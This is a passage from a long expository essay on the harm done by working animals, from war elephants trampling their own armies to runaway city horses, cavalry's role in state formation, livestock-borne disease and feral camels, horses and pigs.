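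Training is weakest against inborn behaviour that the job provokes, as with the Brelands' pigs, which got worse with practice. The workable solutions are to pick another animal, change the task or keep the trigger out of reach. Training works better against fear, though not reliably. Many dogs get used to loud noise through gradual exposure, but some never do, and a programme has to identify and reject them.

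From October 1943 the Red Army gradually broke up its tank-dog companies and retrained the dogs to find mines. Some of the dogs reportedly kept their anti-tank habits until the end of the war. Evidently, a dog could within a month become less reliable than its handlers needed, yet still try to run under a tank years later.

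## War elephants and the claim that they routed their own armies

The Red Army's tank dogs ran back to their own trenches because battle frightened them. War elephants have a reputation for doing the same on a far larger scale. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one many historians have made, which is that elephants did more damage to their own armies than to the enemy's. If those historians were right, kings in India, Persia and the Mediterranean would have spent fortunes for centuries on a weapon that did them more harm than good.

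### The driver and the hook

An elephant driver, or mahout, sat on the animal's neck and steered it with his feet, his voice and an *ankusha*, an iron hook with a spear-like point. Bret Devereaux, the historian who writes ACOUP, describes drivers as highly skilled men of low status, and says heroic accounts tended to leave them out in favour of the nobleman riding behind. A large Asian bull was about 2.75 metres tall and weighed around four tonnes. The hook could hurt an animal that size but not restrain it, so the driver depended on an elephant that knew him and had learned the work.

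The evidence for how much this acquaintance mattered is indirect. Trautmann (2025), in *Alexander and the Elephants*, notes that Indian drivers and their methods spread west with war elephants. Greeks began to call elephant drivers *Indoi*, "Indians", and the Ptolemies, who ruled Egypt after Alexander, employed Indian staff to catch and train African elephants. In 250 BCE the Romans captured a Carthaginian herd at Panormus, now Palermo. Most of the animals had lost their drivers, and Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, argues that this made them useless to an army that did not know how to run an elephant corps. The Romans drove them round the circus and killed them.

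Armies also deliberately made their elephants more aggressive, which made the driver's job harder. They preferred bulls about forty years old, and handlers used diet, intoxicants and training to bring on musth, a state of much greater aggression. Breeding elephants was too slow, so handlers had only wild-caught animals. While sheepdog breeders had weakened the attack at the end of the dog's hunting sequence, elephant handlers strengthened the aggression and relied on the driver to direct it at the enemy.

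### How drivers lost control

When elephants turned on their own army, ancient writers most often blame a wound. In 153 BCE a Roman army attacked Numantia, a hill town in Spain, with ten elephants. *The Elephant in Rome*, a survey of the ancient texts, quotes the account by Appian, a Greek historian of the second century CE. The defenders had never seen elephants and fled behind their walls, but then a large stone fell on one animal's head. It turned on the Romans around it, its cries set off the others, and soon they were all trampling and tossing Roman soldiers.

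Panic could also spread from an elephant in distress to others that nobody had hit. At Beneventum in 275 BCE, the Romans fought Pyrrhus, a Greek king who had invaded Italy. Several later writers tell a story in which a javelin wounded a young elephant, its mother rushed to defend it, and the other elephants turned and ran back through Pyrrhus's ranks.

The driver was a much easier target than his elephant. Once he was dead, the animal might attack or flee in any direction, and the people nearest to it were often on its own side.

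The best close observations of how elephants react to noise and movement come from circuses. Francis Benedict, a physiologist who published a study of elephant metabolism in 1936, borrowed an elephant that had lived in a city and ignored trains and fire engines. But her keepers had chained her by a front and a hind leg so that she couldn't turn round, and she grew restless whenever something happened behind her. One circus manager told Benedict that a runaway zebra could make a herd pull its stakes out of the ground. A strange dog's barking could excite one elephant and then the rest. But when a heavy thunderstorm reached another herd, the keepers massed the animals side by side, with a man and a hook at each head and a steady elephant at either end of the line, and the herd went on eating its hay.

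Benedict thought elephants were flighty by nature. Trautmann rereads the same observations and finds that these elephants feared what they couldn't see or didn't recognise, stayed calm through familiar noise, and had keepers who expected the hook to work. He adds that nobody had compared elephants with horses, and that even well-trained police horses sometimes bolt or rear. His reading fits the circus evidence better than Benedict's does. But circus elephants were nearly all female, and nobody was shooting at them, so their calm in a thunderstorm is weak evidence of how a bull in musth would react to a javelin wound.

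Armies tried to train war elephants out of their fear. *The African War*, an account of Julius Caesar's campaign of 46 BCE probably written by one of his officers, describes a drill used by Caesar's opponent Metellus Scipio. Slingers stood in front of the elephants and threw small stones at them, as an enemy would. When the elephants turned to run, Scipio's own men threw more stones from behind to turn them back. The work went slowly, and according to the account, even elephants with years of training were a danger to both sides in battle.

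### Nine battles and their sources

Nearly all the surviving accounts come from Romans or from Greeks on good terms with Rome, and most of them wrote generations after the event. Polybius, the earliest historian to cover several of these battles, was a Greek who lived in Rome in the second century BCE. Livy wrote *The History of Rome* about a century later. Plutarch, Arrian and Appian were Greeks living under the Roman Empire, and Zonaras was a Byzantine monk who summarised older histories. The gaps in the last column are approximate.

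| Battle | Elephants | Whom they harmed or disordered | Who reports it, and how long afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydaspes, 326 BCE | 200, with the Indian king Porus | Both armies, and in the end mainly Porus's | Arrian, 460 years |
| Heraclea, 280 BCE | 20, with Pyrrhus | Mainly the Romans, whose horses bolted; a wounded elephant then confused the others and stopped the pursuit | Plutarch, nearly 400 years; Zonaras, 1,400 |
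| Beneventum, 275 BCE | Unknown; the Romans took 4 or 8 alive | Pyrrhus's own men | Plutarch, 380 years |
| Panormus, 250 BCE | Up to 140, Carthaginian | The Carthaginians' own men | Polybius, 100 years |
| Metaurus, 207 BCE | 10 or 15, Carthaginian | Both sides alike (Polybius); first the Romans, then their own side (Livy) | Polybius, 60 years; Livy, 190 |
| Zama, 202 BCE | 80, with Hannibal | Roman light troops and Hannibal's own cavalry (Polybius, Livy); Roman infantry (Appian) | Polybius, 60 years; Livy, 185; Appian, 360 |
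| Magnesia, 190 BCE | 54 Seleucid against 16 Roman | The Seleucids' own infantry formation | Appian, 350 years |
| Numantia, 153 BCE | 10, Roman | The Romans, after the defenders had fled | Appian, 310 years |
| Thapsus, 46 BCE | 60, with Metellus Scipio | Scipio's own men | *The African War*, a few years at most |

In eight of the nine battles, at least one source reports that elephants harmed or disordered their own side. But these battles are famous, several of them because the elephants panicked, and a different selection would make elephants look more effective. According to Plutarch, Pyrrhus's elephants caused the greatest havoc of the day among the Romans at Asculum in 279 BCE. At the Bagradas River in 255 BCE, nearly a hundred Carthaginian elephants helped destroy a Roman army of about 15,500, of whom only some two thousand escaped. At Ipsus in 301 BCE, Seleucus, a former officer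 of Alexander's, kept the enemy's cavalry out of the battle with elephants, which the horses refused to go near.

No account of the nine battles records how many men the elephants killed on each side. Without those numbers, nobody can check whether elephants did their own armies more harm than good, and accounts can differ even on which side the elephants harmed.

At Zama, Hannibal put his eighty elephants in front of his army. In Livy's account, reprinted in 2013 as *Scipio Africanus Crushes Hannibal at Zama and Subjugates Carthage*, the Roman trumpets frightened many of them back onto Hannibal's left wing. Others charged and killed some of the Roman light troops. The rest of the light troops made way and threw javelins from both sides until these elephants also turned and scattered the Carthaginian cavalry on the right. In Appian's *The Punic Wars*, the drivers on the wings took their wounded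 elephants out of the fight. In the centre, he writes, the elephants trampled heavily armoured Roman infantry until the Roman general Scipio told his cavalry to dismount and stab the animals, which then withdrew too. He doesn't mention the elephants harming any Carthaginians. Appian is probably wrong, because Polybius broadly agrees with Livy and wrote long before Appian. But Livy used Polybius as a source, so their accounts aren't independent.

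### The chisel and mallet

Livy's best-known passage on elephant control describes the battle of the Metaurus, a river in Italy where two Roman armies trapped Hannibal's brother Hasdrubal. Livy writes that the elephants' first charge threw the Roman front ranks into confusion. As the fighting grew fiercer and louder, the drivers could no longer manage the elephants, which rushed about between the two armies "just like ships drifting rudderless".

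According to Livy, the drivers killed more of these elephants than the enemy did. Each driver carried a carpenter's chisel and a mallet. When his elephant ran out of control among its own side, he placed the chisel between its ears, at the joint of the head and neck, and drove it in with all his strength. Livy calls this the quickest known way to kill so large an animal once it was beyond control, and he credits Hasdrubal with introducing it.

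The chisel's one advantage as an emergency stop was that the driver already sat within reach of the spot he had to strike. But he could use it only if he was still alive and on the elephant's neck, and the driver's death was one of the main reasons an elephant went out of control. Using the chisel also killed the elephant, so a driver had a reason to delay until the animal was already among his own infantry.

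Polybius wrote more than a century before Livy and doesn't mention a chisel. In his account, the ten elephants stood between the two forces in a crossfire of javelins and kept throwing both lines into confusion. Six died with the men on them. The other four broke through the lines, and the Romans later captured them, abandoned by their Indian drivers. For Livy to be right as well, drivers must have killed at least four of the six, and Polybius, who interrupts his story to praise Hasdrubal's generalship, must have left out Hasdrubal's invention.

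Appian, in *War against Hannibal*, gives Hasdrubal fifteen elephants, which would allow for a few more elephant deaths, but he wrote later than Polybius and Livy. Livy's other numbers for the battle are also suspicious. He reports 56,000 dead on Hasdrubal's side, while Polybius reports at least ten thousand.

The practice is more believable because of a later writer, Ammianus Marcellinus, a Roman officer who joined the invasion of Persia in 363 CE. His *Res Gestae* (translated in 1935) describes Persian elephant drivers with knives tied to their right hands. If a driver wasn't strong enough to control his elephant, he would cut through the vertebra between its head and neck before it could turn and crush his own people. Ammianus says elephants had done this at Nisibis, a Roman fortress city, and Encyclopaedia Iranica confirms that the Persians' elephants failed completely in their siege of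 the city in 350.

Ammianus was in a good position to know about the knives, but he is less reliable on their purpose. He credits Hasdrubal with the method, a claim he almost certainly took from Livy, and he may have used Livy to explain what he saw. He doesn't describe any driver using a knife. Some Persian drivers were probably ready to kill a runaway elephant. The story of Hasdrubal's chisel may be true, but the evidence for it comes only from Livy.

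### Trautmann's argument that the proof is circular

Trautmann accepts that an elephant which lost its driver could hurt the soldiers around it, but he rejects the claim that elephants hurt their own side more than the enemy. In his account, the Romans came to this belief gradually and settled on it near the end of the Republic, about the time they gave up war elephants after Thapsus. He argues that later writers then applied this belief to earlier wars.

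The clearest case is Quintus Curtius Rufus, who wrote a Latin history of Alexander more than three centuries after the king's death. Curtius has Alexander tell his troops that he despised elephants and never used his own in battle because he knew they did more damage to their own side than to the enemy. Before the Hydaspes, Curtius has him predict that Porus's elephants will trample Porus's men, which they then do, although Alexander had fought no earlier battle that could have taught him this. None of the other surviving histories of Alexander contains these speeches.

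Alexander's conduct doesn't fit them either. He took fifteen elephants from the Persians after the battle of Gaugamela and received twelve more at Susa. Near the Indus he hired local elephant hunters and went with them after a herd that a fleeing people had left behind, which brought his total to fifty-five. He left India with about two hundred. On the way home he sent the elephants by an inland route, while he led troops through a coastal desert where many starved. After his death his officers competed for elephants, and Seleucus got five hundred from the Indian king Chandragupta in a peace agreement.

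Curtius's view reached modern scholars through two books. Pier Damiano Armandi, a retired artillery colonel who had fought for Napoleon, published a military history of elephants in 1843. The Greek manuals on elephant tactics were lost, because nobody had much reason to copy them once Rome stopped using the animals, so Armandi reconstructed the tactics from descriptions of battles. He concluded that the great generals had always distrusted elephants. But the descriptions came from Roman-period writers, and Armandi had no way to detect what they had added, which may have included the distrust itself.

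Benedict then cited both Curtius and Armandi in his book on elephant physiology, and so turned a Roman military opinion into a supposed fact about the animal. After that, scholars could repeat it without evidence. Trautmann quotes Juliet Clutton-Brock, an authority on domestic animals, who wrote in 1999 that an elephant under a shower of arrows will sensibly turn round and do worse damage to its own army.

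Trautmann has one good example of later authors altering what they copied. Diodorus, a Greek historian of the first century BCE, describes an attack on the Greek city of Megalopolis by Alexander's former officer Polyperchon. The defenders buried wooden frames set with upright spikes in the path of his elephants. A later anonymous fragment replaces the frames with caltrops, small devices with one spike pointing upwards, and adds wooden towers, probably a later invention, to the elephants' backs. So an author could unknowingly update a battle to match the warfare he knew. However, these changes concern equipment and don't show that anyone altered an account of which side the elephants trampled.

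A fight in southern Italy in 209 BCE comes closer to showing that. A Roman officer named Flavius struck Hannibal's leading elephant with the iron spike of a standard. The elephant ran into the one behind it, and the attack collapsed. In Livy's version, two elephants fell in the gate of the Carthaginian camp, so the fleeing soldiers had to scramble over the ditch and rampart, where the Romans killed most of the eight thousand who died. Plutarch, in his life of the Roman general Marcellus (Perseids online edition), says only that killed and wounded elephants caused the greatest slaughter. A reader who had not seen Livy would assume that the elephants trampled thousands of people.

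Livy himself writes in this passage that a panicking elephant kills more men on its own side than it did among the enemy, because fear drives it harder than its rider's commands do. Curtius has Alexander say almost the same thing.

### Evidence that the harm was real

Trautmann overstates his case on the Hydaspes. He writes that Arrian, usually the most trusted of Alexander's historians, describes a long back-and-forth and does not clearly support the idea that the elephants did more harm to their own side. But Arrian writes that the elephants, once the fighting had penned them in, hurt friends no less than enemies, and that Porus's soldiers suffered more from them in the end because the Macedonians had room to step aside. Devereaux cites the same passage as evidence that the elephants were driven back into Porus's infantry.

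Trautmann could correctly reply that Arrian also wrote long after Rome had given up elephants, but this reply makes his theory very hard to test. If he treats every account of elephants harming their own side as possibly contaminated, and every account without such harm as reliable, no ancient text can be evidence against his theory.

Some of the evidence is also too early for his explanation. Polybius, writing about a century before Thapsus, reported that wounded elephants at Panormus turned on their own troops, trampled them and broke their ranks. *The African War* describes Scipio's elephants at Thapsus turning round under a hail of stones and trampling the men behind them, and its author was probably there. That author had a motive to make Caesar's enemies look foolish, but if he invented the scene, he didn't take it from a later doctrine.

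Elephants therefore did trample their own side in several wars, and reliable witnesses saw it happen. But nobody has shown how often it happened, or that it usually outweighed the harm to the enemy.

Arrian's point about room also suggests that elephants trampled their own side more because of where they were placed than because they were nervous. An elephant tends to run away from whatever is hurting it. Armies usually placed elephants directly in front of their own infantry, so an elephant fleeing the enemy ran into soldiers packed too tightly to get out of its way, whereas the enemy had usually spread out to avoid it. Commanders could reduce the danger by leaving a gap, although infantry farther back could not protect the elephants as well. At the Bagradas, the Carthaginian infantry followed a safe distance behind the elephants, and the Romans who got through them were in disorder when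 they met infantry still in formation.

### Why Rome gave up elephants and India kept them

If elephants weren't a greater danger to their own side, the Romans must have abandoned them for some other reason. Rome conquered three powers with elephant corps (Carthage, the Seleucids and the Ptolemies) and let all three programmes die. Devereaux explains this mainly by cost. He estimates that each of the 54 elephants at Magnesia ate as much as about eighteen cavalrymen with their horses and servants. An elephant also needed drivers, feeders, doctors, guards and specialists to chain its feet. An animal that expensive had to help win battles, and one that ran off the field was a waste of money even if it hurt nobody.

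The countermeasures, by contrast, cost almost nothing, because soldiers used the javelins they already had and needed only practice and a plan. Rome's worst defeats by elephants (Heraclea, Asculum and the Bagradas) all came before 250 BCE. By the 80s BCE, a Roman general's most dangerous enemy was another Roman army, which knew how to beat elephants. A general who bought elephants would be buying an expensive weapon to use against the opponents best prepared for it, as Metellus Scipio did.

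This argument is stronger than the Roman one because it doesn't depend on how many of their own men elephants trampled, but it relies on hindsight. Devereaux takes Rome's later victories as a sign that it chose well, but Rome won for many reasons, and it was far from any supply of Asian elephants. He thinks the same reasoning explains why China, which had disciplined infantry and access to elephants, never adopted them. Trautmann thinks Chinese farming had left too little forest and pasture, and Devereaux accepts that this was part of the reason.

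Indian armies used elephants for about two thousand years, until gunpowder reduced their role in battle. Ancient writers credit the Nanda kings, who ruled the Ganges valley in Alexander's day, with three or four thousand. It is hard to believe that so many rulers would have failed to notice if their elephants regularly routed their own armies. The Indians knew that a bull in musth was dangerous, wanted him for that reason, and trusted their drivers to manage him in most circumstances.

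Long use doesn't prove that elephants won battles, though, because they also served a political purpose. Drawing on Trautmann's earlier book, Devereaux argues that riding an elephant made a king visible to his whole army and showed that he could afford what nobody else could. Indian states without kings rarely kept many elephants, even where they were cheap. In the *Ramayana*, one of the hero's tests of whether his brother is a good king is to ask if he is protecting the elephant forests. Royal display can't fully explain the use of elephants, since Carthage was a republic and had a large elephant corps. But Indian kings wanted elephants for both war and display and had a supply nearby, so an elephant that was only moderately useful in battle could still be worth feeding.

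### How opponents learned to cause panic

However much harm elephants did to their own armies on average, enemies learned to cause it. Alexander's infantry had no special method at the Hydaspes. They stayed in close formation, which was a bad way to meet elephants, and won after hard fighting. Within about a decade, Damis, who had served under Alexander and knew elephants from Asia, led the defence of Megalopolis. He buried spikes that wounded the animals' feet while his men shot at the drivers.

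The Romans tried several ways of fighting elephants before they settled on one. They are said to have built three hundred wagons with swinging spikes and burning grappling hooks for the battle of Asculum, but these did not stop the elephants. Devereaux doubts the story. He is also sceptical of the story that the people of Megara covered pigs in pitch, set them alight and drove them squealing at a besieger's elephants. Its main source is a collection of clever stratagems, and it concerns a single siege.

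Light infantry succeeded against elephants by staying out of reach and throwing javelins from the side. They needed only to frighten the animals, not kill them. At Panormus, the Roman commander Metellus had light troops harass the elephants, draw them towards a trench below the city wall, and jump into it when the elephants came too close. Soldiers in the trench and on the wall then defeated the elephants with missiles. At the Trebia in 218 BCE, Roman light troops stabbed Hannibal's elephants under the tail, where the skin is soft.

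The late Roman military writer Vegetius collected these methods, and *The Elephant in Rome* quotes his list. He thought the safest was to have slingers kill the drivers and the soldiers on the elephants' backs. The driver was the weakest part of the system, because one stone could kill the only person able to direct a four-tonne animal. Vegetius also advised opening the ranks to let elephants through, then surrounding and capturing them. At Zama, Scipio had arranged his infantry in advance with lanes between the units.

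Armies with elephants responded by raising the young ones with pigs, so that squealing would not alarm them. Metellus Scipio trained his elephants before Thapsus by having stones thrown at them. Armies also sometimes regained control during a battle. When the elephants at the Trebia began to turn on the Carthaginians, Hannibal had them driven to the end of the line and sent against Rome's Gallic allies, who fled.

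A driver had to keep his elephant obedient through every sight, sound and injury of a battle, while the enemy only had to find one that it could not bear. They did not need to control the elephant, because once frightened it was a danger to the crowded army behind it. Success against people who had never seen an elephant was therefore a poor guide to how the same animals would behave against soldiers who had studied them. Before the battle of Thapsus, Caesar got his horses used to elephants, and in the battle his archers and slingers drove Scipio's sixty elephants back into their own lines.

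## How much harm working animals have done

Working animals have caused harm by disobeying people, by obeying them, through side effects, and by breeding outside human control. Some war elephants disobeyed their drivers and trampled their own infantry. Cavalry horses carried armies to the cities those armies destroyed. Herd animals passed diseases to their keepers. Camels and horses that their owners turned loose bred into large herds that nobody manages. These kinds of harm differ enormously in scale, and harm from disobedience is the best recorded but probably the smallest.

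### Runaway horses in cities

In 1900 Manhattan alone had 130,000 horses, according to The Henry Ford's *Horse-Drawn Vehicles in the City*. Horses and horse-drawn vehicles killed 200 people in New York that year, at most one for every 650 horses. An article quoted in the blog post *Figures* (2012) compares this with the 344 people who died in car accidents there in 2003, and concludes that the per capita death rate was about 75 per cent higher in the horse era. Census populations of 3.4 million and 8.1 million give a difference of about 37 per cent.

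Revs Institute's *Been There, Done That* gives an earlier figure of four deaths and forty injured pedestrians a week in 1867. That is also about 200 deaths a year, but in a city of fewer than a million people, so either the streets became several times safer by 1900 or one of the figures is wrong.

Horse-drawn vehicles seem to have been deadlier than modern cars, but probably less deadly than early ones. In Chicago in 1916, horses killed 16.9 people for every 10,000 horse-drawn vehicles, and CHEKPEDS's *The Horse Manure Problem of 1894* quotes a writer who calculates that this was nearly seven times the rate for cars in 1997. But by the National Safety Council's count, American cars killed about 33 people per 10,000 vehicles in 1913. Historians disagree about the comparison. *miles per oat* (2008) reports that McShane and Tarr think horse-drawn vehicles caused more accidents per vehicle than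 cars later did, while Greene, who wrote *Horses at Work*, does not accept that horse traffic was so deadly.

Many of these deaths involved no disobedience. The Revs Institute lists drunk drivers, speeding, collisions and overturned carriages alongside bolting horses, although it suspects that skittishness contributed most. New York's 200 deaths are therefore an upper limit on the deaths disobedient horses caused there that year. People at the time treated the danger as ordinary. Scientific American's *Kicking Horses Are More Deadly Than Lightning* reprints an 1898 item meant to calm readers who feared thunderstorms, which pointed out that a horse's kick was more likely than lightning to kill them in New York.

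A runaway horse endangers people on the few streets it runs down. It may frighten another team of horses, but it soon tires, falls or hits something, and the horses a mile away keep working.

### Cattle, dogs and elephants

Australian coroners recorded 254 deaths involving animals between 2000 and 2010. Horses accounted for 77, cattle for 33 and dogs for 27. Many of the deaths involving horses were falls, in which the horse may not have been at fault.

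Cattle kick more often than they charge, but *Death and injuries caused by cattle* notes that charges and trampling cause worse injuries, and that cattle also crush people in stalls and trucks. Investigators examined 21 deaths in four Midwestern American states from 2003 to 2008 and judged that in 16 the animal had struck the person on purpose. Most of these animals were kept for beef or milk, so the figures illustrate the harm a large animal can do at close quarters but don't measure the danger of ploughing with oxen.

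In the United States, dogs killed 468 people from 2011 to 2021, according to *Number of Deaths Resulting from Being Bitten or Struck by a Dog* (2023). Yearly deaths ranged from 31 to a high of 81 in 2021. The count covers all dogs, and most American dogs are pets.

Elephants are much more dangerous per animal. About 15,000 Asian elephants live in captivity, and *Asian elephant calf physiology and mahout perspectives during taming in Myanmar* explains that most of them work with no barrier between them and their handlers. The Heritage Animal Task Force, an animal-welfare group in the Indian state of Kerala, has counted 526 people killed by captive elephants there in about fifteen years. That is roughly 35 deaths a year from a population of several hundred elephants. A campaign group's count may be too high, but even if the true number were half as large, a Kerala elephant would have been many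 times more likely to kill someone than a New York horse.

The danger is greatest during musth, a hormonal state that adult bulls enter periodically for anywhere from a few days to several months. Testosterone rises to many times its usual level, glands between the eye and the ear ooze, and the bull may attack a mahout he has obeyed for years. Handlers usually take him off work, chain him and reduce his food until musth passes. This depends on the mahout recognising the early signs and the owner being willing to lose the income.

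Experienced mahouts are getting scarcer. *Non-Invasive Assessment of Physiological Stress in Captive Asian Elephants* attributes a growing reliance on unskilled men to poor pay, and reports that their handling puts elephants under stress and can make them violent. For *Investigating changes within the handling system of the largest semi-captive population*, Crawley, Lahdenperä and colleagues (2019) interviewed 23 long-serving workers and 210 current mahouts in Myanmar's timber industry, and found that today's mahouts are younger and less experienced. Neither study measures how many deaths inexperienced handling has caused.

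A violent elephant can kill only the people within its reach. At a crowded festival that may be several people, but the violence doesn't spread to elephants in the next town.

### Cavalry and the growth of large states

Horses probably did far more harm by obeying than by disobeying. They let soldiers attack and leave before an enemy on foot could respond, and several researchers have tried to measure how this affected the size of states.

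*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulation that divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres across. Each farming square began as an independent society. Those bordering the steppe began with military technology, representing chariots and cavalry, which gradually spread outwards. Societies attacked their neighbours, and were more likely to win if they had more territory and more of the institutions that hold large groups together, such as a professional bureaucracy. Better military technology made the loser more likely to adopt the winner's institutions.

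The researchers compared the model's results with maps of real states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The model explained 65 per cent of the variation in where and when such states existed, but only 16 per cent when the researchers made warfare equally intense everywhere.

Thomas (2013), in *Did chariots & cavalry drive social complexity for 3,000 yrs.?*, objected that nothing in the model from Turchin's group is specific to horses. The "military technology" could be any advantage that spread from the same places. Turchin's group had tried placing the technology at random, and the model then fit badly. Thomas wanted a harder test that started it in Egypt, Mesopotamia, the Indus valley and northern China, which already had complex societies. He expected this to give the same results as the original model. He also argued that chariots in the Near East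 spread first as prestige goods for the elite and became important in war only later. In that case, large societies could have developed before horse warfare.

A later study used historical data to separate cause from effect. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, drew on a databank of 373 societies in 35 regions. They tested whether 17 factors, including irrigation, trade, religion and class divisions, predicted a society's complexity a century later, once its present complexity was taken into account. The strongest predictor was a variable for the arrival of iron and cavalry. Their equation for the size of a society, leaving out random variation, is

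$$S_{t+1} = -0.24 + 1.2\,S_t - 0.04\,S_t^2 + 0.10\,A_t + 0.00002\,L_t + 0.16\,C_t$$

$S$ combines population, territory and the size of the largest settlement on a scale where one unit means a tenfold increase. Each step of $t$ is a century. $A$ is the farm yield in tonnes per hectare, $L$ is the number of years since farming began, and $C$ goes from 0 to 2 when iron and cavalry arrive.

With a yield of 1.5 tonnes and 5,000 years of farming, $S$ settles at about 5.0 if the society lacks iron and cavalry. With them it settles at about 6.3, which makes the society roughly eighteen times larger. After four centuries, $S$ has risen only about 70 per cent of the way.

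Big Think reports that the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder asked how anyone could confidently credit cavalry with the very large empires when they appeared 300 to 400 years after it. The equation produces a delay of about that length, but Turchin's group fitted it to the same history, so the match is weaker support than it looks. The archaeologist William Taylor accepts that horses changed societies but points out that nobody is sure when riding began, which makes any delay hard to measure.

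Turchin and his co-authors argue that large states can't have caused cavalry, because stateless people on the steppe invented it. But this doesn't explain why states adopted it. China went to great lengths to get enough warhorses, and a small, poor state could not have done so. Cavalry and large states may therefore be linked partly because richer states could afford more warhorses.

In *The Horse, Battles, and the State* (2022), the economist Motohiro Kumagai tackled this problem by looking for places where horses were easier to adopt for reasons unrelated to the power of the state. He identified them by their distance from Tell el-Ajjul, near Gaza, where archaeologists found the oldest metal bit, and by how well their climate suited wild horses. Places that these factors favoured took up cavalry earlier, formed states earlier and saw more battles, and the battles came after cavalry. The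 method works only if distance from Tell el-Ajjul affected states through cavalry alone. This is a demanding assumption for a site so close to some of the earliest civilisations, although Kumagai checked several alternative explanations, such as the spread of iron.

The Americas are a useful comparison because they had no horses until Europeans brought them. Once horses reached the Great Plains, the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains and raided deep into Mexico. The Aztecs, whose armies and supplies moved on foot, controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres. The Incas, however, built an enormous empire without horses or iron, so cavalry was clearly not the only way to build a large state. They did have llamas to carry supplies, so animals may still have mattered as transport.

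On balance, horses probably helped large states to form. But none of these studies counts the dead, and a large state may also suppress fighting within its borders. Evidence of the harm itself has to come from particular wars.

### The Mongol conquests

The Mongol conquests of the thirteenth century are the hard case, because the horses did what their riders wanted and the killing was immense. According to Kumagai's sources, the army that attacked Khwarazm, an empire in Central Asia and Iran, had 150,000 soldiers, 140,000 of them cavalry. In Hungary in 1241, Mongol troops covered 180 miles in three days.

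The usual estimate of 40 to 60 million deaths in the Mongol conquests goes back to McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) and relies heavily on a supposed loss of 35 million people in China. The demographer John Durand, whose work they used for that figure, had warned that the Mongol censuses were probably very incomplete, so part of the supposed loss was living people who weren't counted. Plague may account for some of the rest.

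Figures from the time are also unreliable. Hulagu, the Mongol prince who took Baghdad in 1258, told the French king that he had killed at least two million people. W. W. Norton's *The Mongol Transformation of Afro-Eurasia* warns that he was boasting to win an ally, and a common modern figure is about 200,000. Estimates of the deaths in Hungary range from about a tenth of the population to half. The Mongol conquests as a whole very probably killed millions, but nobody can say with confidence how many.

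It is also unclear how much of this to attribute to horses. Mongol soldiers did much of the killing on foot, after engineers from conquered countries had broken down the walls, and people made every decision to massacre a city. People on the steppe had ridden for some two thousand years before Genghis Khan without conquering so much. The Mongols' organisation and aims made their conquests so deadly, but without horses a people of perhaps a million could not have fought in China, Iraq and Hungary within two generations.

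### Diseases from herd animals

People who live close to animals catch some of their diseases. In *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025) looked for microbial DNA in the teeth and bones of 1,313 people spanning 37,000 years. They found no diseases of animal origin before about 6,500 years ago. Such diseases became more common from about 6,000 years ago and peaked about 5,000 years ago, when keeping livestock was widespread and herders were migrating out of the steppe.

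Poor preservation does not easily explain why the older remains lack these diseases, because bacteria from the mouth and the soil turn up in every period. But the method works best for infections that fill the blood with microbes, and it cannot detect RNA viruses such as measles and influenza. Sikora's team also could not reliably identify brucellosis, an infection people catch from cattle, sheep and goats. *Paleopathology Meets Public Health* describes brucellosis bacteria in a sheep that lived 8,000 years ago, so a disease people could catch was present in herds well before the first animal diseases appear in the human samples. *Probing the zooarchaeological record across time and space for ancient pathogen DNA* searched 346 animal bones and teeth and found traces of 29 kinds of microbe, but could firmly confirm the age of only two.

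These studies prove little about working animals in particular. Oxen began pulling ploughs and people began riding horses at roughly the time when animal diseases became common, but people were also eating, milking and sleeping beside their herds. Researchers cannot tell from DNA in a human tooth whether an infection came from a plough ox or a goat. Some infections came from neither, such as plague, which Sikora and colleagues found in 42 people and which lives mainly in wild rodents. Working animals may have done more harm by carrying infected people from place to place, on horseback or in carts, than by infecting people themselves.

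The harm that animal diseases have done to people is easier to see in later periods. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* lists measles, smallpox, influenza and tuberculosis among the diseases that Europeans took to the Americas and that may have come from livestock. The link to livestock is uncertain for some of them. Genetic evidence has undermined the old idea that people caught tuberculosis from cattle, and the closest known relatives of the smallpox virus infect camels and gerbils.

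The case for measles is stronger, because its closest relative was rinderpest, a cattle plague. The World Health Organization estimates that measles killed about 2.6 million people a year before mass vaccination. If the virus did come from cattle, a few unnoticed infections led, over many centuries, to more deaths than any army caused. After those first infections, the virus spread from person to person without cattle.

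### Animals that breed without control

Working animals that go feral can do damage long after people stop using them. Importers brought at least 10,000 camels to Australia between the 1840s and 1907 to carry supplies across the interior. When trucks took over in the 1920s, many owners released their camels instead of shooting them. By 2008 there were several hundred thousand, and researchers put the damage at more than A$10 million a year. In 2009 about 6,000 thirsty camels came into the settlement of Docker River and smashed water tanks and pipes. A government project then spent A$19 million over four years and removed about 160,000 camels, mostly by shooting them from helicopters, but roughly 300,000 remained.

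Feral horses are harder to remove because people like them. In 2025 the US Bureau of Land Management counted about 73,000 wild horses and burros on its land, nearly three times as many as it thinks the land can support. The law protects them and the public opposes killing them, so the bureau rounds them up and feeds more than 60,000 in captivity. This takes most of the programme's budget. The herds left on the range grow by 15 to 20 per cent a year, fast enough to double in four or five years.

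Feral pigs do more damage, although people kept pigs for meat and not for work. The US Department of Agriculture puts their cost to American farming at about $2.5 billion a year. A sow can have two litters a year, and biologists in Texas estimated that people would have to remove about two thirds of the state's feral pigs every year to stop the population from growing. Hunters and trappers were removing less than a third. Eradication has worked on islands, where pigs can't walk in from neighboring land. On Santa Cruz Island in California, hunters divided the land with fences and killed all 5,036 pigs in a little over a year.

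Free-roaming dogs kill by far the most people, because they spread rabies. The standard estimate is 59,000 human deaths a year, nearly all from dog bites and most of them in Asia and Africa. Many of these dogs have owners, so feral animals are only part of the problem, and disease is as much to blame as the failure to control breeding. Vaccinating about 70 per cent of dogs stops rabies, whereas killing them rarely does because other dogs soon replace them. Latin American countries have used vaccination to cut human rabies deaths by more than 95 per cent since the early 1980s.

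### Comparing the four routes

| Route | Useful figure | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobedience | 200 deaths in New York in 1900 | City records | Includes drivers' mistakes |
| Obedience | Probably millions of deaths in the Mongol conquests | Chronicles and incomplete censuses | The total could be wrong several times over, and people gave the orders |
| Side effects | About 2.6 million measles deaths a year before mass vaccination | World Health Organization estimate | Cannot separate working cattle from other cattle |
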